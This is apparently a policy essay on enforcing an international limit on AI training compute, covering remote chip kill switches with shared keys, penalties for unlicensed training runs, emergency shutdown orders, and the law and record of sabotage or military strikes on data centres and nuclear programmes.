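In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, an August 2025 post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a kill switch into a chip would create a permanent flaw outside the user's control that hackers could exploit. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. But independent experts have made a similar argument about encryption. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 leading computer scientists, argued that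 giving police special access to encrypted data would create a concentrated target for attackers.

Stolen keys are a realistic worry. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary, whose department runs export controls. Accidents can be just as disruptive. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A mistake in a licensing system could similarly disable the chips that run hospitals, banks and power grids.

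These examples count most strongly against a single key that can stop every chip. A thief who steals the key to a licensing system can keep forbidden chips running, but cannot stop lawful ones just by signing more licences. Stopping those would take another step, such as destroying the system or revoking valid licences. Separate keys for different regions, long licences for essential services, a tested backup and a way to reverse every shutdown would limit the damage further.

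Chinese objections are partly about who would control the switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese officials have also warned the company against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Beijing may have used the issue to promote Chinese chips. Even so, a government would be reckless to run its economy on hardware that a rival could turn off without anyone else's agreement, and Washington would presumably object to a switch that China controlled.

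### Sharing the keys

Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963. Each held a key, and neither could launch a missile alone. Cryptography allows the same arrangement with more countries. If n governments hold keys and a renewal needs k signatures, n − k + 1 refusals would stop the chips. A violator that holds one key would need k − 1 other governments to sign to keep the chips running.

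| Governments holding keys | Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Other keys the violator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If only two governments sign the chips' licences, either the accused can renew its own licences or the accuser can stop the chips alone. Requiring signatures from four of five governments seems a better compromise, because an accuser needs one ally to block renewal and a violator needs three to obtain it.

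The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors use remote deactivation, so that the Executive Council can disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". As with inspections, the United States or China could presumably veto an order against its own chips. If the chips needed a licence that both countries had to renew, either could stop them by refusing, much as snapback reversed the veto over sanctions on Iran. Scher and colleagues mention such a licence for new chips as a way to discourage withdrawal, but leave it out of the treaty text.

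### Mutual kill switches in a crisis

A stronger option, suggested in the notes to the draft, is for the United States and China to put kill switches in each other's clusters. Either country could then permanently shut off the other's chips, for instance if the other left the agreement. This would be a powerful deterrent, because no ally could veto the response and the violator would have no computing power left at those sites.

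An off switch could also be dangerous in a crisis unrelated to AI limits. During a confrontation over Taiwan, a government might shut down its rival's chips to disrupt the rival's economy or armed forces. Fear of this could lead either side to remove the switches from its own chips early, and the other would probably assume it was preparing for a prohibited training run. A country could also use its switch by mistake. If each of the two countries had a 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance of at least one such error in ten years would be 18%.

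Unlike a nuclear strike on a rival's missiles, shutting off a rival's chips doesn't stop the rival from doing the same in return, as long as it keeps its kill-switch controls on separate computers. Neither side therefore gains much protection by acting first. But China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, so it might expect to suffer less from a mutual shutdown.

Making the shutdown temporary would remove much of the danger. At the prices used earlier, mistakenly pausing chips for a week would cost about 1% as much as permanently disabling them. The pause could lapse after seven days unless a third government agreed to extend it. This would still interrupt a prohibited run, and both countries would know that neither could use the switch to shut down the other's chips permanently.

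The two governments could also exempt chips that run emergency services, and military sites if inspectors have another way to rule out training there. A waiting period before the shutdown would give leaders time to correct a false alarm, but it can't be long, because 100,000 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in three days.

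## Set criminal and civil penalties for domestic violators

If a company trains a model past the compute limit, its government can use courts and police to stop the training run, without sanctions or remote locks, but only if the company has broken a law. None of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China makes it an offence to train a model above a compute limit.

### What current law punishes

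California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP. The three states place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
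|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | The same, plus a missing audit or disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | State attorney general; emergency management agency for the daily penalty |
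| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, or refusing information or access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| China's generative AI rules, since August 2023 | Public services that break content, data or security rules | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
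| US Export Control Reform Act | Exporting controlled chips without a licence, including attempts and conspiracies | 20 years in prison and $1 million; separate civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal, or a fixed sum if that is higher | Justice Department for crimes, BIS for civil fines |

New York's penalty clause (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026) is nearly identical to California's (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Both states started with larger penalties. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's original penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes modest.

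The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* comes closest to a licensing rule. It bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only lists owners, addresses and contacts, and no official has to approve the training. A company that ignored the rule during a 29-day run would owe $29,000 in daily penalties.

The Commission's powers are much stronger. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for testing and require the provider to reduce its risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the evaluators' access can extend to source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must first send the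 company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. However, the act allows companies to train past 10^25 FLOP, the point where extra safety duties begin. It also exempts research and development on a model before the model reaches the market.

China's rules have a similar gap, since they exempt developers who do not offer their services to the public. American export law carries the longest prison terms in the table, but it mostly concerns moving chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips or computing for AI training may need a licence if the supplier knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. This is about as close as American criminal law comes to a training offence, and it depends on the model's purpose, not on how much compute is used.

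### The bill that would create the offence

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers who deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers could still train a model and keep it in-house without permission.

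In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter from it. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violating or circumventing the pause, or attempting to. Companies would face forced dissolution, termed a "corporate death penalty". Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the secretary could change the threshold and that individual employees could be barred from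 working in the industry for ten years.

This bill would make it a crime to train above a compute limit during the pause. Its limit is ten times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so the United States would need a lower limit to comply with that draft. The bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it because this Congress ends in early January 2027. Wilkins is unsure whether moderate Democrats will support it.

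### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research and on domestic police to help find chips. A treaty binds governments, so each member would have to pass laws applying its terms to companies and people. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model because it requires members to criminalize anything the treaty forbids, including when their citizens do it abroad. But it sets no deadline. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 and passed its implementing law in October 1998, and dozens of members still lacked complete legislation more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. An AI agreement should require governments to pass these laws before they receive any benefits of membership.

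The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited anyone from producing fissionable material (the fuel for reactors and bombs) without permission from the new Atomic Energy Commission. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone planned to build a bomb. A willful violation, attempt or conspiracy carried up to five years in prison, or 20 if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The American chemical weapons law is harsher, allowing a court to impose any number of years in prison for knowingly developing, producing or possessing a chemical weapon.

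The sponsors of the Sanders bill describe its 20-year maximum as similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but American law has set a minimum of 25 years for that crime since 2004.

### Drafting the offence

An unlicensed-training offence could combine features of both laws.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Starting, continuing, directing or funding a training run designed to exceed the limit |
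| Threshold | 10^24 FLOP for any new run; 10^22 FLOP without a licence; 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models |
| Mental state | Knowledge or recklessness for a crime; negligence for a civil fine |
| Company | Liable when staff or contractors train on its behalf |
| Directors | Liable if they approved the run, or knew of it and could have stopped it |
| Engineers | Liable if they knowingly took part; immune if they report it first |
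| Cloud provider | Civil fine for failing to check customers; criminal liability for knowingly hosting the run |
| Attempt and conspiracy | Same maximum penalty as the completed offence |

The word "designed" matters because a good response will stop the run early. If the crime were complete only at 10^24 FLOP, officers who cut the power at half that amount would have to prove an attempt. They can usually work out the intended size from the developer's own files. For a standard language model that uses all its weights on every token,

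training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

so a model with 70 billion weights reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. Engineers normally choose both numbers before they start. The law should count every stage of training, at every site, or a company could split one large run into several small ones.

The mental state that a law requires for conviction affects who goes to prison. The 1946 act used "willfully", and in modern export cases that word generally requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. "Knowingly", the word in the chemical weapons law, requires only that the defendant knew the facts, here the size of the run. Adding recklessness would cover a director who deliberately avoided finding out. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the Sanders bill punishes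 reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Punishing recklessness seems fair for a limit that a company can calculate beforehand, and much less fair for a ban based on what a model might become.

Deciding how far up the company liability should reach is harder. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem. Holding directors responsible for their position alone is reasonable when the penalty is that small, but a 20-year sentence should require proof that they knew of the illegal training run or recklessly ignored it.

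Engineers are more useful as witnesses than as defendants. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given amnesty to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. The same rule could work for a secret training run, which also requires many people. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois's whistleblower law protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. Technicians who install servers should be protected too.

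The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) is a useful starting point for penalizing cloud providers. It would have required operators of computing clusters to assess customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and fined operators who didn't. A later version also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

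### Which penalties could deter a company

Suppose a company uses 100,000 of its own H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs $139 million. Suppose also that its chips are worth $3.1 billion, that it earns $20 billion a year worldwide, and that it expects the model to bring $2 billion in profit after costs. The result depends heavily on the assumed profit.

The deterrence formula given earlier applies here, with pr as the chance that the authorities detect the run and convict the company. The table assumes that this chance is 50% and that the company forfeits the model before profiting from it.

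| Penalty | Loss on conviction | Keeps the $2 billion profit? | Expected result of cheating | Chance of conviction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | Yes | $2.0 billion gain | Impossible |
| 3% of revenue | $600 million | Yes | $1.7 billion gain | Impossible |
| 20% of revenue | $4 billion | Yes | Breaks even | 50% |
| Forfeiture of the model | $139 million | No | $930 million gain | 94% |
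| Forfeiture of the model and chips | $3.24 billion | No | $620 million loss | 38% |

A $1 million fine is 0.7% of the cost of the run, so a company could treat it as a small fee. The EU's fine of 3% of revenue is also too low here, even if conviction is certain. It would hurt Alphabet far more, because 3% of its 2024 revenue is over $10 billion. But some AI start-ups have plenty of investors' money and almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence had no product in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. The maximum EU fine for a company like that would be €15 million.

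Forfeiture works best in this example, but only if the company owns the chips. A company that rents them would lose only the model and the $139 million, as in the fourth row, so the court should also be able to fine it the value of the chips it used. California's vetoed bill also tied fines to compute, but its final version capped the first fine for the most serious violations at 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $14 million in this example.

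If the expected profit is $20 billion, forfeiture of the model and chips deters a violation only when the chance of conviction exceeds 86%. A company that believed it was about to build superintelligence might expect a much larger profit. Prison terms would then matter more, because shareholders can pay a director's fine but can't serve the director's sentence. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research found much stronger evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. A reliable five-year term might therefore deter better than a 20-year maximum that courts rarely impose.

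### Stop the run first and prosecute later

Even a quick prosecution would come too late to stop the run in the example, which takes 29 days. Under the US Speedy Trial Act, prosecutors have 30 days after an arrest to bring charges and generally another 70 to begin the trial, and judges can exclude many kinds of delay from these limits. In the chip-smuggling cases, charges often came years after the shipments. Officials therefore need orders they can obtain within a day.

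| Order | Who can issue it | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | A judge, without hearing the company first | Hours | Expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it |
| Licence suspension | The licensing agency | Hours | Legislators must first create the licence |
| Search and seizure warrant | A judge, by telephone if necessary | Hours, plus travel | Officers must know which machines and files to take |
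| Power disconnection | A judge or agency, addressed to the operator and the utility | Minutes once staff are ready | Backup generators, and other customers in the building |

The times are estimates for the United States if the paperwork is drafted beforehand. Each day of delay lets 100,000 H100s do another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A prosecutor should therefore have a template application on file and a judge on call who has security clearance and some training in the subject.

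The 1946 act let the Atomic Energy Commission seek an injunction against someone who was about to break the law, and the chemical weapons law allows one against mere preparation. A judge normally wants evidence of irreparable harm before issuing an emergency order, so the new law could state that exceeding the compute limit counts as such harm.

A licence would allow a faster response, because the agency could suspend it and hold the hearing afterwards. Aviation regulators already work this way. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 170 aircraft without waiting for a court to find Boeing guilty of anything.

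Power companies may not be able to cut off a paying customer on request, so the law must authorize them to do so and protect them from lawsuits. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new users of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in a grid emergency. A similar rule for data centres could cover both grid emergencies and compute violations. The disconnection order must also cover the data centre's own generators, and a warrant must cover the saved model checkpoints.

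A dishonest company may refuse to unlock its storage. In 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but then hired someone else to break into it, so no court settled whether the government could force a company to help (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). A law against unlicensed training should explicitly require companies to help investigators unlock their storage.

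Bernabei and colleagues also worry about who would see the information that inspectors collect. They suggest limiting it to details such as weight snapshots and whether a run crossed the threshold, and excluding the training data. A court could seal any seized weights so that neither officials nor competitors could use them.

### Speech, vagueness and selective prosecution

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban on publishing algorithms would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge. A limit on how many operations a company may run is easier to defend, because it regulates an industrial activity and leaves people free to write about it. The draft agreement's restrictions on research should go in a separate law, so that a court could strike them down without removing the compute limit.

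The nuclear precedent includes a warning about restricting speech. In March 1979, the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The injunction came quickly, but it could not stop others from working out the same idea, and the government dropped the case that September after other publications had printed similar information.

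The Sanders bill is too vague about what it bans. Reason points out that the bill prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of them is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products now in use. A company cannot know in advance whether a prosecutor will decide that its system accelerates research "greatly".

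Broad definitions can also weaken a law in court. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The Supreme Court read the law more narrowly and threw out the conviction. A numerical limit avoids most of the uncertainty about what a law covers. The licensing agency could settle remaining questions, such as how to count failed runs, by giving binding answers within a few days to any developer who asks.

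A government can use even a clearly worded law to prosecute its critics while sparing its friends. American defendants rarely win claims of selective prosecution, because *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) requires them to show that prosecutors spared similar offenders. One safeguard is to let career prosecutors decide on charges and require them to publish their reasons whenever they close a case against a company that exceeded the limit.

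### Companies that leave and governments that protect them

If violators face prison at home, a company might train abroad. Moving 100,000 chips is slow and conspicuous, but renting them in another country may take only a contract. Countries that want an AI industry could welcome the business. Bernabei and colleagues name France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as states that might be reluctant to join an American-led system.

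The home government can apply its law to citizens wherever they work, following Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would usually need extradition to bring them back, and most extradition treaties allow this only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Every member therefore has a strong reason to adopt the same offence and threshold. These measures would not reach foreign staff in a country outside the agreement.

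A government that doesn't want to prosecute its own leading company is a harder problem. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into a Saudi contract held by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Britain had already joined an anti-bribery convention that forbids members from letting relations with another state influence such investigations.

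The United States then prosecuted BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to conspiring to make false statements and paid a $400 million fine. A compute agreement could similarly let any member prosecute a company that used that member's chips, cloud services or banks for a prohibited training run. This would be useful against companies that do business in several countries, though the BAE case took years.

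So that other members can act sooner, the agreement could treat a government's failure to stop a prohibited training run as a violation by that government. The government might have 48 hours after receiving credible evidence to obtain an emergency order, and a few months to bring charges or explain publicly why it will not. If it missed the first deadline, the other members could begin the sanctions and supply cutoffs they had prepared, without waiting to learn whether it was protecting the company or was just slow.

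## Plan for cyber operations and military force

A government that owns its chips and has expelled the inspectors can withstand most of the measures described so far, so stopping its training run might require sabotage or an attack. Under one proposal, the treaty would permit this, while according to another, rivals would deter each other by threatening sabotage, with or without a treaty.

### What Article XII permits

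Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets any party take protective actions if there is credible evidence that a state or private group is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target can be inside or outside the agreement, including a country that has formally withdrawn.

The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must follow milder steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker also has to publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when inspectors verify that the violator has surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The article rules out annexation, regime change and the taking of resources. Other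 parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, so a target that disputes the evidence can claim that the promise doesn't apply. Nor does it bind countries outside the agreement. The public statement is also hard to reconcile with covert sabotage. Because it can be delayed until "security permits", it could be delayed indefinitely, so the article needs a deadline or at least a confidential statement to the Council.

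A larger problem is that the draft presumes unauthorised training above its limits is meant to produce superintelligence, so a probably harmless run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could in principle qualify for an air strike. The proportionality test is the only safeguard against this. A separate and much higher threshold for force, perhaps 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency, would make such a mistake less likely.

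### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the other proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that states would fear a rival building a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it had sole control of it, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states could not rely on the rival's promises, but they could damage its project, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. A state should therefore expect sabotage if it tries to get far ahead, and this should deter it from trying.

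To make this situation safer, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a ladder of escalation that governments understand, starting with covert sabotage and with physical attacks near the top. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, and using inspections so that governments do not have to rely on spies to decide whether an attack is justified. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like this may be the default if nobody negotiates anything better. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and reliably sabotage it.

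### Does the law allow a strike on a training run?

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft cites Article 51 and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting first.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever use force before it is attacked. Those who think this is sometimes legal usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A UN panel accepted in 2004 that a state could strike first against an imminent attack, but said that it should take less immediate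 threats to the Security Council.

Some governments read "imminent" more loosely. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles on self-defense against terrorist groups. The factors for judging imminence include how likely and how large the attack is, and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. Britain adopted these factors in 2017. The last factor fits AI rather well, since a violator can copy the weights as soon as training ends.

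But even on the looser reading, somebody has to be about to carry out an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. The state might never use the model as a weapon, and if the fear is that the state will lose control of the model, it doesn't intend an attack. A unilateral strike on a training run would therefore probably be illegal today, and so would threatening one, which is a problem for both MAIM and Article XII. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. They may turn out to be right, but they are predicting what the law will become.

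State practice on attacking nuclear facilities has already shifted somewhat. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. After bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The Council did not condemn the strikes, though the United States would have vetoed any condemnation.

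The UN Security Council can authorise force against any "threat to the peace", even if no armed attack has occurred. This is the soundest legal basis for a strike, but it is unavailable against a permanent member or its close allies because that member can veto the authorisation.

Cyber operations are easier to justify legally if their effects are mild. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial but influential study of the law on cyber conflict, classifies Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force. An operation that only interrupted a computation might not be one. A state injured by a treaty violation may take proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, if they do not involve force. A compute agreement could therefore give its members a legal basis, which they would lack under MAIM alone, for disrupting a violator's training run. It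 would not give them that basis against a state that never joined, because the agreement would not bind that state.

### Can a state consent to being attacked?

Article XII seems to avoid these difficulties because its parties agree in advance that others may act against them. Under the general law of state responsibility, valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful, within the limits of the consent, which is why one country can lawfully invite another's troops in.

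Force is harder to justify by consent that a state gave years earlier in a treaty. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A defender of Article XII could answer that force used with consent is not aggression. Whether that answer works largely depends on whether a government can withdraw its consent when an attack is imminent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could end its consent to Ugandan troops without any formality, but that consent did not rest on a treaty like this one.

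Two earlier treaties that allowed intervention give different reasons for caution. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey act in Cyprus with the "sole aim" of restoring its constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece, and its troops are still there, even though the treaty limited the purpose of intervention in writing, as Article XII does. The African Union's founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, but Burundi's government objected, and the union's leaders declined to send the force without the government's consent.

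Advance consent is still worth having because it would make it harder for the target to claim surprise and easier for other members to stay out of the fight. But a government that joins a strike because its lawyers said the treaty makes it legal would be relying on an argument that no court has accepted.

### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

Nobody has used force to stop an AI training run, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. The delay estimates in the table are disputed, and several come from the governments that carried out the attacks.

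| Target and date | Action | Estimated delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | Israeli air strike | Reactor never ran; effect on a bomb unclear | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | War, then UN inspections | Programme ended | Nobody found a revival |
| Iraq, December 1998 | Four days of American and British strikes | One to two years, for missiles | No inspections for almost four years |
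| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, September 2007 | Israeli air strike | Apparently permanent | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Natanz, Iran, 2009–10 | Stuxnet | Very little to two years | Enrichment soon recovered |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes | A few months to two years | Inspectors lost access; a wider war followed |

The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor used to be the standard example of a successful preventive strike. In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it delayed one route to a bomb but sped up the weapons programme overall. Using Iraqi sources that had become available after 2003, she found that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium, that inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it, and that Iraq's leaders had not firmly committed themselves to a bomb. The attack gave them a reason to commit, and they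 began enriching uranium in secret, with far more money and staff. By 1991 they were close to being able to build a weapon. A defender of the strike can still point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and nobody can say for certain whether it would have had one without the strike.

That secret programme also escaped most of the bombing in 1991. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the war, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20. They removed the weapons-usable uranium and destroyed the equipment, which the aircraft could not do. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it.

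Force played a part in this, because Iraq accepted the inspectors only after losing a war. But Operation Desert Fox, the December 1998 strikes meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, ended monitoring. The inspectors left hours before the bombing and did not return until November 2002. Their absence contributed to the false belief that Iraq had rearmed.

Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created together, avoided an open attack. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant around the time the worm was active. Obama administration officials estimated that it delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Jon Lindsay, in "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare" (2013), judged that the worm did only modest and temporary damage. It also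 required years of preparation, detailed intelligence and the resources of powerful states. For a training run that lasts 29 days, those years of preparation would have to come before the run began.

The June 2025 strikes on Iran were far heavier. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and nine days later the United States attacked Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and two other sites. In an early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. The strikes left outsiders knowing less about the programme than before, and the dispute is still unresolved nearly 18 months later because Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites.

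In "Attacking the Atom" (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear programmes, from those of the Second World War through the Syrian case. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, mostly by destroying equipment that the target needed, but they doubted that future attackers could repeat these successes. There are few cases, and governments chose targets they thought they could destroy, so the record may make force look more effective than it is. Syria was the clearest success, but it had only one reactor, built with North Korean help, and later fell into civil war.

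### Data centres under attack

Data centres have already been attacked in wartime. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March 2026, a few days into the wider war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Some of the damage came from the water used to put out fires. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

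Cloud companies spread a region's work over several sites, called availability zones, so that one can take over when another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the Emirates lost two of their three zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed. Those affected included banks, other businesses and government bodies, according to The National (2026).

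Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that in mid-September, more than six months later, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the Emirati sites and was still working on the other two. Data that customers had stored only in the lost sites is gone, but most customers of the Emirati region had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

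Ukraine had a similar experience in 2022. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that Russia hit a government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion. But Ukraine had changed its law days before the war to let it move government data to clouds abroad. Recovery from a cyberattack can be even faster. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. The company restored service in about eight days.

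None of these attacks targeted a training run. Ordinary cloud work is easier to move than a job that needs tens of thousands of linked chips, so a violator might find recovery much harder than Amazon's customers did. But a violator that expected an attack would have prepared better than they did.

### How data centres differ from enrichment plants

| | Enrichment plant | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
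| Finding it | Can be small and buried | Hard to hide above about 10 MW |
| Protecting it | Iran put one inside a mountain | Needs so much power and cooling that burial is difficult |
| Replacing it | Iran makes its own centrifuges | Chips come from a few companies |
| What it produces | Uranium, which nobody can duplicate | Weights, which anyone can copy in minutes |
| Who else relies on it | Hardly anyone | Possibly banks, hospitals and government offices |

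The comparison partly favours the attacker, since Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground. This advantage may not last, as the UAE is considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Whether a violator can replace destroyed chips depends on who it is. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, Haranas reports. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example are worth about $3.1 billion, or five days of that budget. A small state that has lost access to Nvidia and TSMC could replace them only through smugglers. A supply cutoff that is already working therefore prolongs the effect of a strike more than a second wave of bombing would.

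A violator can recover from an attack much faster if a copy of the partly trained model survives elsewhere. Suppose an attack destroys all 100,000 chips on day 20 of a 29-day run, and the violator has another 10,000 H100s. It would need 90 days to finish the remaining nine days' work from a surviving checkpoint, or 289 days to start again without one.

Partial damage achieves very little. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A 29-day training run that lost 11% of its chips would take less than four days longer. MIRI adds that a cyberattack on hardware would have to reach different kinds of chips run by different organisations, and that operators could limit the damage by switching machines off once they noticed the attack. Developers who find that someone has tampered with a model can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

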